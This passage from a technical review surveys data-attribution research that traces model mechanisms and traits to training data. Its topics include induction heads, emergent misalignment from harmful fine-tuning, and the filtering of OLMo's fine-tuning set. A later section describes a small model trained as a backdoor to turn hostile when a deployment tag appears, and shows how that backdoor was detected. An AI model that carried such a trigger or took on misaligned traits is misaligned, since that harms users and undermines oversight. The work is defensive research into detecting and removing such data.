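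The arithmetic experiments also show why it is risky to judge a type of data by its top-ranked examples. Worked examples and bare facts such as "88 * 2 = 176" were more than twice as common in both the most helpful 5% of blocks and the most harmful 5% as in the corpus overall. Their overall value became clear only when the researchers deleted each type entirely. Without worked examples, a 152M model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after random deletions. Without bare facts, it solved 126. The worked examples had the same format as the test, which partly explains their importance. For induction heads, Chen and colleagues did add up all the scores, and they found more positive influence than negative.

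They also applied the attribution method to two much larger models, OLMo-2-1B and OLMo-2-7B, but only inspected the top-ranked text. It contained repeated phrase templates, tables of monthly figures, and web-page code, all plausible sources of induction heads. They didn't retrain the models, so nobody knows whether removing this text would slow the formation of induction heads. Computing the scores for the 7B model took only 384 GPU-hours, so the main obstacle to testing this is the compute needed for retraining.

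### Susceptibilities

Chen and colleagues regard earlier evidence on data and induction heads as mainly observational, including *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) and a method that measures how components respond to small shifts in the training mixture. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, call this response a susceptibility. If q is the original distribution of text and q′ is some other text, such as computer code, the shifted mixture is

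q_h = (1 − h) q + h q′.

The method considers a cloud of possible weights around the trained model. Weights with a lower loss L_h on the mixture are more probable:

p_h(w) ∝ exp(−nβ L_h(w)).

The constant nβ sets how strongly the cloud favours low loss, and in practice an additional penalty keeps it near the trained weights. For a given component, φ is the increase in the original training loss when the component's weights move away from their trained values and all other weights stay fixed. Write ⟨φ⟩_h for the average of φ over the cloud. The susceptibility is the rate at which this average changes as the new text enters the mixture:

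χ = (1/nβ) d⟨φ⟩_h/dh at h = 0.

Adding a little of the new text makes weights less probable if they do comparatively badly on it. Differentiating the exponential turns this into a covariance over the original cloud,

χ = −Cov(φ, L′ − L),

where L′ is the loss on the new text. Researchers can therefore estimate χ by sampling weights near the existing model, without training on the new mixture.

For example, take a component with a single weight w, a trained value of 0, and an original loss of ½w². With nβ = 1, w has a variance of 1 and φ = ½w² has an average of 0.5. Suppose the loss on the new text is 1.5w², which has three times the curvature. The covariance formula then gives χ = −1. If the new text makes up 10% of the mixture, the forecast average falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The exact average is 0.5/1.2, or about 0.417.

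The average falls because the new text constrains the weight more tightly. An ordinary influence function would predict no change in φ because the slope of φ is zero at w = 0. Susceptibilities can detect changes in curvature that a first-order estimate at a single point misses.

But the tightness of this constraint is not the same as a component's activity or causal effect. Baker and colleagues found very little correlation between a head's susceptibility for a token and the change in loss on that token when they switched off the head. A correct forecast from susceptibilities could therefore be a poor guide to how much the head contributes to the output.

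Researchers computed susceptibilities for many thousands of tokens and all 16 heads of a two-layer attention-only transformer with 3 million parameters, then used principal component analysis to find the main patterns. The strongest pattern, which accounts for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second, mostly reflects word boundaries. The second pattern accounts for only 1.83% and 0.39%, but it separates the heads of the known induction circuit from all the others. Among tokens, it contrasts repeated token pairs with word endings. The same division of heads appeared in all four training runs.

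*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) applies susceptibilities to Pythia-14M and finds responses to hundreds of patterns in text, from basic syntax to the conventions of particular fields. But the estimates depend on the quality of the sampling, and Baker and colleagues say the effect of the sampler's settings is still poorly understood.

### Choosing data to produce a mechanism

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, reverse the calculation. They start with a desired internal change and work out which change in the data should produce it. Let μ be the list of component averages and h the list of weights on different kinds of text. If χ is now the matrix of all the susceptibilities, then for small changes

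dμ = χ dh,

and the smallest change in the data that should produce a desired dμ is

dh = χ⁺ dμ.

Here χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which replaces the inverse when χ isn't a square matrix. If a pattern in the data has only a weak effect on a pattern of components, the formula requires a large change in the data. Some internal changes may be impossible to produce by reweighting the available text.

In an experiment on the 3-million-parameter transformer, Wang and Murfet used the second principal component to score individual training tokens. They then weighted the loss on tokens with strong induction scores by zero, one, two or four, and trained four new models at each weight. With a weight of zero, induction heads almost never formed. With a weight of two or four, they formed earlier and had higher prefix-matching scores. Models with the normal weight of one usually had one induction head, while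 those with a weight of four often had three.

Chen and colleagues only delayed the formation of induction heads, probably because they removed about a tenth of the sequences and left many repetitions in the rest. Wang and Murfet removed the loss on every strong instance of the pattern. As a side effect, the models did worse on the original text and responded differently to numbers, parts of words and opening brackets.

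In another experiment, Wang and Murfet tried to control which of two algorithms a small transformer learns. The transformer had to classify sequences of parentheses as correctly nested or not. The training data left out sequences such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order, so a model could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or just by counting. Wang and Murfet used the omitted sequences to test which algorithm a model had learned, since only a model that counts would accept them.

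The researchers assumed that training favours the algorithm that the data constrains less tightly, as Bayesian theory predicts when both fit equally well. They measured susceptibilities in finished models of both types, and found the kinds of sequences that should make one algorithm more tightly constrained than the other. They then trained 100 models on each of three datasets:

| Training data | Intended effect | Average accuracy on the omitted sequences |
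|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" sequences | favour counting | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" sequences | favour nesting | 0.497 |

Both shifts in behaviour went in the predicted direction, and all 100 models trained on extra "almost nested" sequences learned to count. But the internal prediction was wrong for the "almost equal" sequences. They were expected to constrain the counting solution more tightly, but they loosened the constraints on both solutions, more so for nesting. Checking only the behaviour would have missed this error. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a linear forecast.

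Calculating the susceptibilities for the induction experiment took about 500 times as much computation as training the model. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall for larger models and propose training a separate model to predict the susceptibilities.

### Decomposing a completed run

Eichin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ExPLAIND*, explain how a finished training run produced a model. They divide the total change in an output, a loss or an internal activation among the model's parameters, the training examples and the training steps. At each step, the change in m along the straight line between the old and new weights equals the average slope of m along that line times the movement of the weights. Since the movement is a sum of contributions from training examples plus a term for weight decay, the total is

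m(θ_N) − m(θ₀) = Σ over steps [average slope × (contributions of examples + weight decay)].

The decomposition is exact even over thousands of steps, and it also handles AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, which carries part of each example's gradient into later steps. When the researchers evaluated the slope at 100 points per step, the decomposition reproduced every classification by three small networks. With ten points, it reproduced only 74.8% of the classifications by the one transformer among them.

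The contributions add up to the actual change in m, whereas influence scores computed at a minimum of the loss add up to zero. But the calculation requires the weights from the completed run, and a contribution does not measure the effect of removing an example. In the earlier case of two identical training examples that maintain a mechanism, the decomposition would attribute about half of the mechanism's growth to each copy, though removing one would hardly change the result. Eichin and colleagues say they did not design the method for causal explanation. In tests of predicting the effect of removing data, it performed about as well as an older gradient method, TracIn, and slightly worse than another, TRAK, but none of the methods did well.

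The decomposition can still suggest hypotheses to test. In a transformer that memorised modular addition and only later generalised, it indicated that the middle layers formed a useful representation before the input and output layers adapted to it. The researchers copied the trained attention layer and first MLP matrix into new models with otherwise random weights, and the new models generalised within 200 steps. For the 1.7-billion-parameter EuroLLM, they had to use 37 checkpoints and simulate one update from each. MLP layers contributed most of the early improvement, and attention layers became more important after about 60,000 steps.

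### From pretraining to fine-tuning

All the experiments on induction heads used models trained from scratch, but the influence formula also applies to fine-tuning. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) applies the idea to supervised fine-tuning examples in a case study of refusal. Fine-tuning datasets are also much smaller than pretraining datasets, so researchers can often score every example.

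It is less clear whether the findings about repetitive text carry over to fine-tuning, because a model normally has its induction heads before fine-tuning starts. In the Pythia experiments, extra repetitive text made these heads form sooner but left their final strength about the same, so there is little reason to expect it to strengthen heads that are already mature. But if a mechanism is still weak when fine-tuning starts, and the run ends before it stops growing, data that speeds up its growth will also leave it stronger.

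The effect of a dataset also depends on what the model has already learned. In *MathaMAGICal*, two 86M models were trained on the same 800 steps of arithmetic. The one pretrained on code then solved 130 of 200 test problems, and the one pretrained on web text solved 26. A list of the data that influenced one model could therefore be misleading for a model with a different history, or for the same model later in training. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) similarly argues that the examples that influenced a model most in the past need not be the best ones to train it on next. For induction heads, text from different stages of training was interchangeable, but those stages were within about a thousand steps of one another.

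Deleting or duplicating data may also work less reliably in fine-tuning. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that influence estimates in language models sometimes correspond only weakly to the effects of filtering or reweighting data. It compares both methods with rewriting the influential responses.

Susceptibilities are also hard to apply to fine-tuning because they describe the effect of a small addition to the existing data mixture, and fine-tuning often replaces the mixture completely. In the one-weight example, the linear forecast was nearly right when the new text made up 10% of the data. At 100%, it predicts that the average of φ falls from 0.5 to −0.5, which is impossible because φ can't be negative. The exact equilibrium value is about 0.17. A short fine-tuning run would also stop before the weights reached that equilibrium.

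## Tracing fine-tuning data to concept directions and sparse features

Chen and colleagues could trace training text to an induction head because researchers already knew what such a head does and how to measure it. Researchers rarely understand the circuit behind a trait such as malice or flattery, but they can often find a direction v in a layer's activations that represents the trait. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) estimates how each fine-tuning example changes the model's activation along such a direction.

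### Influence on a direction

Influence functions for language models usually estimate how training data affects the loss on one test answer. That loss is a poor measure of a trait, because many of the answer's words are unrelated to the trait. In one example, a fine-tuned model answers a question about revenge by recommending a black-market weapon, but also mentions identity checks, privacy and speech laws. Kowal and colleagues grouped the influential training data by topic. The top topics for the loss on this answer included legal terms, tax relief and food, while those for an "evil" direction included historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

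(The topics came from the SAE features of a Gemma model, while the fine-tuned model was Qwen2.5-7B. The features only sorted texts by subject, so the comparison doesn't show which of Qwen's own features grew stronger.)

The new target is the projection of an activation onto v,

f_v(x, θ) = v · a(x, θ),

where a(x, θ) is the activation at a chosen layer when a model with weights θ reads the text x. With f_v as the measured quantity m, the influence formula becomes

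I_v(z) = −∇f_v(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Kowal and colleagues leave out the minus sign, but without it a positive score would mean that the example lowers the activation.

### Four steps to a cheaper score

This calculation still needs an inverse Hessian and a gradient for every training example. Kowal and colleagues simplify it until only activations are left.

Let J(x) be the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of the layer's activation on x with respect to the weights. By the chain rule, the gradient of f_v is J(x)ᵀv. The gradient of the training loss is J(z)ᵀu, where u is the slope of the loss with respect to the activation on the training example. (This expression omits the weights in later layers, but they have no effect on f_v.)

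The first step replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix:

I_v(z) ≈ −vᵀ J(x) J(z)ᵀ u = −vᵀ M u.

This discards the curvature of the loss, as gradient similarity does.

The matrix M = J(x) J(z)ᵀ describes how learning carries over from the training text to the test text. The second step sets M to the identity as well, which leaves

−v · u.

The formula no longer depends on the test text x, so using the score means assuming that an example pushes the activation on every other text exactly as it pushes its own. Suppose v = (1, 0) and M has rows (0.1, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.1). An example that pushes its own activation by (1, 0) shifts the test activation along v by 0.1, while one that pushes by (0, 1) shifts it by 0.8. Setting M to the identity gives these examples scores of 1 and 0, which reverses their ranking.

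The third step gets rid of the gradient. The model reads the prompt p once with the training response y and once with its own current response y′, and the difference between the two activations takes the place of −u:

v · [a(p, y) − a(p, y′)].

This is the projection difference, which comes from earlier work on "persona vectors", directions that represent character traits. It is only loosely linked to the previous formula. The vector −u is the change in activation that would make y more probable, and Kowal and colleagues assume that it points from the model's own response towards the training response. Both quantities are close to zero in one important case, when the model would confidently have given the training response anyway.

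The last step drops y′ and leaves the vector filter,

v · a(p, y).

The vector filter saves time by not generating the model's response to every prompt, but it ignores how the model already responds. Suppose two training responses both have a projection of 3, while the model's own responses to the two prompts have projections of 3 and −1. The vector filter gives both examples a score of 3. The projection difference gives them 0 and 4. The model has little to learn about the trait from the first example because its own response already has the same projection.

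Kowal and colleagues computed Concept Influence with the fine-tuned model's weights and used that model's answers as test texts. They recommend the projection difference and the vector filter for anticipating what data will do, because these need only a direction and the model before fine-tuning. Both could therefore be used to forecast changes in a model's values. However, the experiments tested how well the scores rank examples within a dataset, not whether they predict how far the dataset will move the activation.

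### Filtering half-harmful datasets

The main experiments concern emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow harmful dataset makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Kowal and colleagues used four datasets: prejudiced or conspiratorial opinions, dangerous medical advice, code with security holes, and wrong solutions to GSM8K's school math problems. Half the examples in each dataset were harmful and half were harmless. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA for one pass over the data, and an LLM judge scored the models' answers from 0 to 100 for evil and for sycophancy.

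For the two gradient methods, Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions, they averaged the gradients over the five answers from the fine-tuned model that showed the trait most strongly. They approximated the Hessian with EK-FAC and used only the attention weights. They then ranked the training examples by each method, removed the highest- or lowest-ranked ones, and retrained.

Removing the top-ranked examples substantially lowered the trait scores. Training on only the top 10–20% could make a model more evil than training on the full dataset. For insecure code, training on the full dataset gave an evil score of about 1, while training on a selected subset gave about 10. Half of the full dataset was harmless, so part of this increase may come from leaving out examples that counteract the harmful ones.

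For the evil trait in Qwen, Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. For sycophancy, both Concept Influence and the projection difference beat ordinary influence functions, and the projection difference did best on opinions and medical advice. Ordinary influence functions also did worse than the direction-based methods on Llama, where even the vector filter worked well. Training on insecure code did not make Llama misaligned, so there was nothing to filter out of that dataset.

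The low-compute scores worked best when the training data resembled the questions that revealed the trait. On the mathematics mistakes, the vector filter sometimes completely failed to identify the harmful examples for Qwen, and the projection difference became less reliable than influence functions. Setting M to the identity is a likely reason. A wrong sum doesn't read as evil, so its projection is low, yet training on wrong sums can still make a model more evil in other contexts. To detect this, a score has to account for how training on one text changes the model's behavior on others.

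The correlations between the scores also fit the derivation. The three direction-based methods generally agreed with one another more than the two less compute-intensive ones agreed with influence functions. Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions share the Hessian and the training gradients, but their scores had a correlation of only 0.37–0.45 with each other on every dataset except medical advice. The choice of target evidently matters a good deal even when the rest of the calculation is the same.

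| Method | Time for 1,000 examples | What it computes for each example |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds | A gradient |
| Influence function | 1,161 seconds | A gradient |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds | Two activations and a generated response |
| Vector filter | 57 seconds | One activation |

The first two times exclude the time spent preparing the inverse Hessian. At these rates, a million examples would take about 13.5 days with Concept Influence and 16 hours with the vector filter.

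### Datasets in which every example is harmful

Sorting a half-harmful dataset may require little more than recognising harmful text, which a language model can do by reading. In a similar test on a mix of emergent-misalignment and benign data, *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* found that an LLM judge did best, followed by a probe.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, using datasets that contained only bad advice, on cars, careers or education. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples at a time and trained twelve models for each filtered dataset, with different random seeds and data orders. They built their influence target from the tuned model's sampled answers to 44 test questions rather than from a direction, weighting each answer's gradient by how aligned the answer was compared with others to the same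 question.

The model trained on all the career advice gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random fifth of the data barely changed that rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Filtering with WildGuard, a classifier for harmful text, had much less effect, raising the rate to about 47% at most.

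Influence scores carry information that a harmfulness label doesn't. When Paulo and colleagues mixed good and bad advice in equal parts, WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, and better than EK-FAC influence scores did. But filtering with EK-FAC changed the misalignment rate at least as much as filtering with WildGuard.

The researchers divided the data into tenths by influence score and trained a separate model on each. The model trained on the most influential tenth had a misalignment rate 20 percentage points higher than one trained on a random tenth. The rate declined roughly steadily across the ranking, to 20 points below the random baseline for the least influential tenth. Cosine similarity of gradients worked almost as well as EK-FAC, so accounting for curvature helped little.

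It is less clear what makes an example influential. Wrong and overconfident advice tended to score higher, but selecting data by these properties had a weaker effect than selecting it by influence. Models trained on the least influential fifth also learned the narrow task less well, giving bad advice in the training domain slightly under 80% of the time instead of about 95%. So some of the difference in broad misalignment may reflect how strongly each example teaches bad advice.

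The ranking also depends on the model. For car advice, influence scores from most pairs of models had rank correlations of 0.3–0.6, and for career and education advice some correlations were negative. Scores from different training seeds of the same model had correlations of 0.75–0.85. For filtering OLMo's data, scores from Qwen and Llama models were mostly less effective than OLMo's own scores. A developer who wants to forecast which examples will misalign a model should therefore compute the scores on that model.

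### Ordinary post-training data

Kowal and colleagues also tried the methods on OASST1, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote to train assistants. Roughly 2–3% of the conversations are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B-Base on all the English conversations raised its score on MTBench, a test of multi-turn conversation, from 38 to 67, and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3.

The researchers ranked the conversations by their estimated contribution to the evil trait and trained on only the safest ones. The vector filter gave the best result. With 5% of the data, the model matched the MTBench score of 67 from training on the full dataset and had an evil score of 0.8. Some of the improvement may come from training on less data, because both scores tended to rise with the size of the dataset. All the evil scores are very low on a scale that runs to 100, so the experiment tests the removal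 of small amounts of harm.

*Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, applies a similar score to the preference data for OLMo 2 7B. During DPO, this model learned to comply with some harmful requests if they came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Goodfire averaged the difference in activations between the DPO model's responses and the earlier SFT model's to get a direction. It then ranked each preference pair by how closely the activation difference between its chosen and rejected responses matched that direction. Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs and retraining cut the harmful behaviour by 63%, more than a gradient method or an LLM judge achieved.

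Scoring the whole dataset took about 12 GPU-hours, compared with 128 for the gradient method. All the activations come from the SFT model, but building the direction requires responses from the DPO model. The procedure therefore explains a change that has already happened. To predict a change before training, a developer would need a direction from another source.

### Sparse features as targets

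Fine-tuning can also create features that the untuned model lacks. Kowal and colleagues trained a 33-million-parameter story-writing model to produce hostile text whenever a prompt contained a deployment tag. Without using any knowledge of the tag, they found features specific to this training with crosscoders, a type of sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. They then ranked the training examples by their influence on these features. The ranking separated tagged examples from the rest with an average precision of 0.946, compared with about 0.5 for a random ranking. These scores could only be computed after fine-tuning, because the features did not exist before it.

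*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* combines many existing features into a single target. It studies how each fine-tuning example changes how Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct decides whether to refuse a request. It first looks for a layer where refusal depends on a single direction. At layer 10, removing the direction stopped refusals on all 16 harmful test prompts, and adding it caused refusals on 15 of 16 harmless ones. The paper then trains an SAE on that layer and keeps the 75 of 12,288 features whose average activity differs most between harmful and harmless prompts.

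They then fitted a linear model of refusal by ridge regression, which is ordinary linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. Let X be the table of feature activations, with one row per prompt, and let Y be the log-probability that the response begins with "I can't". The coefficients are

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY.

These 75 numbers, called the "symbolic policy", describe refusal rather crudely. On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, the model classified 69.6% of responses correctly, while always guessing the more common answer would have scored 68.0%. On harmful prompts with equal numbers of refusals and compliances, it scored 63.9%, against 50% for guessing.

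The largest coefficients were nearly all negative, even for features that respond to harmful content. The paper attributes this partly to gaps in the model's safety training. For example, the model refused only 32% of the prompts that most strongly activated a feature for generalising about religious and ethnic groups. But the coefficients also have to be negative on balance to fit the refusal scores, because those scores lie around −28, SAE activations are never negative, and the regression has no constant term.

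To estimate the influence of a training pair, the authors took one gradient step on it and measured the changes in layer-10 activations and refusal scores on the test prompts. They converted the activation changes into feature changes ΔX, and combined these with the score changes ΔY to first order:

ΔW ≈ (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ [ΔXᵀY + XᵀΔY − (ΔXᵀX + XᵀΔX)W].

They did this for 100 harmful requests paired with refusals and 100 harmless requests paired with helpful answers. One pair, a refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog, pushed a feature for violent scenes towards refusal, as one would expect. It also pushed the feature about religious and ethnic groups towards refusal and one about copyright requests towards compliance.

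This method uses only the untuned model, so ΔW forecasts the effect of one training step. Like other first-order forecasts, it misses recruitment, because the calculation sets ΔX to zero wherever a feature is inactive.

The influence rankings of the training pairs had a rank correlation of 0.86 between two overlapping sets of several thousand harmful prompts, but they became much less reliable with sets of 2,000. The model was also retrained without pairs that seemed to have the wrong effect. One filter used only the influence scores. In another, human reviewers checked whether a flagged pair had changed any relevant feature in the right direction. An LLM judge then classified responses to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.

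| Training data | Pairs | Accuracy | Harmful prompts refused | Refusals that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned model) | 0 | 85.0% | 74% | 94.9% |
| All pairs | 200 | 79.5% | 97% | 71.9% |
| Filtered by score | 114 | 80.0% | 96% | 72.7% |
| Filtered by score and human review | 166 | 84.0% | 96% | 77.4% |

The score alone gained half a percentage point, which is one answer out of 200. The human-reviewed filter gained nine answers, but it removed only harmful requests paired with refusals. A model trained on 66 refusals and 100 helpful answers may well refuse fewer harmless prompts regardless of which refusals were removed. The authors acknowledge that they need a comparison with random removal, and they trained with only one seed. The test also measured refusals rather than whether the coefficients moved as predicted.

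### Does a higher score mean a stronger mechanism?

A change in one of these coefficients doesn't imply a change in the feature's strength. With a single feature, a single prompt and no penalty, the coefficient is W = Y/X, where X is the feature's activation and Y is the refusal score. If the activation is 2 and the refusal score is 4, the coefficient is 2. Training that halves the activation and leaves the refusal score unchanged doubles the coefficient to 4. So does training that leaves the activation unchanged but doubles the refusal score through some other part of the network.

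Concept Influence measures activity more directly, but its score leaves out how strongly the output responds to a feature, which also affects the feature's contribution. Kowal and colleagues read Qwen's directions at layer 20. Changes in later layers can't affect an activation at layer 20, so the gradient of f_v with respect to those layers is zero, even though they determine how strongly the output responds. If a training example made those layers respond twice as strongly to the evil direction, its score would not reflect that change.

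The retraining experiments measured traits in the models' answers, so they show that the selected data affected behaviour, but not that it did so by strengthening the direction. How researchers find a direction also matters. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses differences between average activations because such directions affect outputs more than those from logistic regression. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) locates a fine-tuning change by comparing representations, then uses activation patching to test whether the layer it found plays a causal role.

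A high projection may not show whether an example strengthens or weakens a behaviour. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* ranked training examples by their influence on a model's tendency to decline unanswerable questions. The examples ranked as most helpful and those ranked as most harmful both had high projections on a direction for unanswerability. The researchers also rewrote the responses in the examples with the highest projections so that they declined to answer. This strengthened the behaviour very little, probably because many of those responses already declined. The vector filter has the same limitation, since it doesn't account for what the model already does.

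The best evidence that a direction can carry a fine-tuning effect comes from intervening on it during training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) extracted a small set of directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The directions came from differences in the model's activations when it processed the same responses after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and after one describing the speaker as careful. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding them to the untuned model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers.

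These results show that the directions can produce misalignment and that removing them prevents it, but removing them also wiped out the bad advice that the dataset was meant to teach. Removing the directions only after fine-tuning eliminated just 36% of the misalignment, so the finished model may express it partly through other mechanisms. Conversely, Glass, Tucker and colleagues found in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) that a suppressed behaviour can return after fine-tuning while the weights along its direction stay almost unchanged.

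Nadaf also tested a forecast, made from the first training step, of how the gap in log-probability between a misaligned and an aligned answer to the same question would change. The predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.77–0.80 across groups of questions, over as many as 375 steps. But most of this success came from predicting which questions were easy to shift, and much less from predicting differences between datasets. The predicted effect was about 7% higher for insecure code than for the same code presented as teaching material, but it was highest for ordinary harmless chat. A developer who used this score to compare datasets would therefore have ranked the chat as the most dangerous of the three.

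## Removing attributed data from OLMo's fine-tuning set

Deleting the right examples can weaken a trait when the dataset is narrow, as Kowal and colleagues found with harmful advice. Goodfire also reduced one harmful behaviour by filtering preference pairs. Most fine-tuning data is much broader. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee (2026) tried to remove seven behaviours that a model learned from a general fine-tuning set. For six of the seven, deleting the data that looked most responsible generally worked no better than deleting data at random.

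### A small version of OLMo's fine-tuning

OLMo 3 is an open language model. Between pretraining and fine-tuning, its developers trained it on 100 billion tokens of higher-quality text, a stage called "mid-training". Rosser and Lee started from the 7-billion-parameter model at the end of that stage. To make repeated retraining practical, they used a 1% sample of the fine-tuning data, about 25,000 examples, and trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter on the attention and MLP matrices in all 32 layers.

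They looked for behaviours that differed between the mid-trained and the fine-tuned model, and settled on these:

- using bold text and other structured formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning liberal on political questions
- giving answers that favour the Chinese Communist Party
- telling upset users that their feelings are valid
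- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

For each behaviour, they wrote 100 test questions and a scoring guide, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the answers. They then used four kinds of score to rank all the training examples by how much each seemed to contribute to the behaviour.

EK-FAC estimated each example's influence on a set of target answers. For the probe, a larger OLMo model generated responses that strongly showed the behaviour and others that strongly lacked it, and logistic regression found the direction that best separated their activations. As with the vector filter, a training document's score was the projection of its activations onto that direction. The activation method adapted Goodfire's, using the shift in activations from the mid-trained to the fine-tuned model. A judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored every document from −5 to 5.

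The judge needs only the text, so it could score a dataset before training. The activation method can't, because it needs the fine-tuned model.

### Deleting a tenth or a quarter of the data

For each behaviour and method, Rosser and Lee removed the top 10% of documents, retrained the adapter from the mid-trained model, and compared the result with that of removing the same number of documents at random. They repeated this with the top 25%. Only refusal responded clearly to the targeted removals.

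The failure is most striking for "your feelings are valid". Only about 50 documents (0.2%) contain "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". Each filter deleted 2,500 documents, but the model still validated feelings as much as before.

The one filter that appeared to work removed the documents that the probe linked to ethical frameworks. It sharply reduced that behaviour, but the retrained model also scored like the mid-trained model on all the other behaviours, so training had apparently failed to turn it into an assistant at all. Researchers can easily mistake this failure for successful filtering if they measure only the behaviour they set out to remove.

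Deleting more and more of the data in the order the judge gave reduced both-sides framing, but random deletion reduced it just as much, so the decline depended on how much data remained rather than which data.

For bold text, they didn't need to rank the documents. They removed the bold markers from every training document, and the share of answers with bold text stayed the same. Poor attribution can't explain this, since the edit covered the whole dataset. The result is surprising enough to need replication, but if it holds, the model must have either produced bold text before this fine-tuning or learned to do so from something else in the responses.

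They also trained the model on coding problems alone, and separately on reasoning and science problems alone. Most of the behaviours appeared anyway. A model fine-tuned only on coding problems leaned liberal and presented both sides of an argument. Bold text and validation were less prominent, and refusal did not increase.

In the reverse test, the researchers added to the coding data the quarter of the documents that the judge or the probe ranked highest for refusal. Refusal came back, and it was stronger than in the model trained on the full set minus the top 10%. This is good evidence that those documents cause refusal, since removing them had weakened it.

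### A dataset with a known cause

To check whether the scoring methods were bad, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which produce emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless conversations. For each method, they removed the 6,000 documents it ranked highest, retrained the model, and sampled 100 answers to each of eight questions.

| Method of removal | Harmful documents removed | Harmless documents removed | Misaligned answers |
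|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Activations | 4,058 | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| Judge | 5,837 | 163 | 0.00% |
| True labels | 6,000 | 0 | 0.00% |

The judge and the probe clearly work here, so their failure on the OLMo behaviours is informative. EK-FAC barely beat random removal, so its failure on OLMo may be due to the method as much as the data.

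The control is also an easier task, because risky financial advice differs from ordinary chat in topic as well as quality, while nobody knows what a document that teaches both-sides framing looks like. The instructions may also have hurt the judge's performance. They told it to ignore the topic and look for signs such as deference, hedging and uncritical reasoning, which are poor clues to what makes a model use bold text.

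Oddly, EK-FAC removed 191 more harmful documents than the activation method did, yet left almost twice as much misalignment. Some harmful documents may cause more misalignment than others, and EK-FAC may have left the stronger ones behind. Paulo and colleagues did find large differences in potency between pieces of bad advice, but in their experiments EK-FAC was good at picking out the potent ones. Alternatively, EK-FAC may have deleted harmless conversations that had been limiting the misalignment. To separate these explanations, one could combine each method's leftover harmful documents with the same set of harmless ones and retrain.

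Chance may also explain part of the gap. With about 800 answers per model, the sampling error on each rate is around one percentage point, too small to account for a six-point gap. But the table has only one rate for each method, and training with a different seed could change that rate by more than the sampling error. Whatever the cause, the number of harmful documents a filter caught poorly predicted the filter's effect.

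### Taught by everything, or already there

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for the OLMo result. Every document may contribute a little to the behaviours through its tone or structure. Or the mid-trained model may already contain assistant personas (characters it can imitate) that have these behaviours, and fine-tuning may only elicit them.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define elicitation as making a behaviour more likely when the model could already produce it with a realistic amount of sampling. Creation brings a behaviour within reach for the first time. They describe elicitation as a reweighting of the untuned model's distribution p₀ over responses y to a prompt x,

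q(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x) exp(R(x, y) / β),

where R is how strongly training favours the response and β is how strongly it holds the model near its starting point. Reweighting can look like a new ability. Suppose there are two possible responses, and the untuned model gives the favoured one 1% of the time. If its advantage in R/β rises from 4 to 6, its probability jumps from 36% to 80%.

The same arithmetic shows why deletion could fail. Suppose the untuned model acts as an assistant 10% of the time, and presents both sides in 60% of its answers as an assistant but only 5% of its other answers, or 10.5% overall. Suppose also that each of 1,000 training examples multiplies the odds of the assistant persona by 1.01, whether or not the example itself presents both sides. After training, the model nearly always acts as an assistant and presents both sides in 60.0% of its answers. Deleting any 250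 of the examples before training only lowers that rate to 59.7%.

Real training needn't follow this model, but a related argument explains why a small amount of data can have a large effect. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, consider a learner choosing among m equally plausible rules. If an example is compatible with only one rule, it removes log₂ m bits of uncertainty. With 1,024 rules that is 10 bits, even if the example's label is just yes or no. A pretrained model that already has the right behaviour among a few candidates may need only a few examples to learn it.

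Teaching works differently when a task has many separate parts. If a model has to see an example of each of 100 concepts, and examples arrive at random, it needs about 519 on average to see them all. Donoway and colleagues propose telling the two cases apart by the excess description length,

EDL = Σ [ℓᵢ − L_test].

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, and L_test is the final model's average loss on new examples. The sum measures how much the model absorbed from the data that carries over to new cases. In their toy model of teaching, the amount absorbed per example rises as the model nears full coverage of the concepts and then falls. Computing the sum requires a finished run, so we can use it to diagnose elicitation but not to forecast it.

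### Prefills and mid-training data

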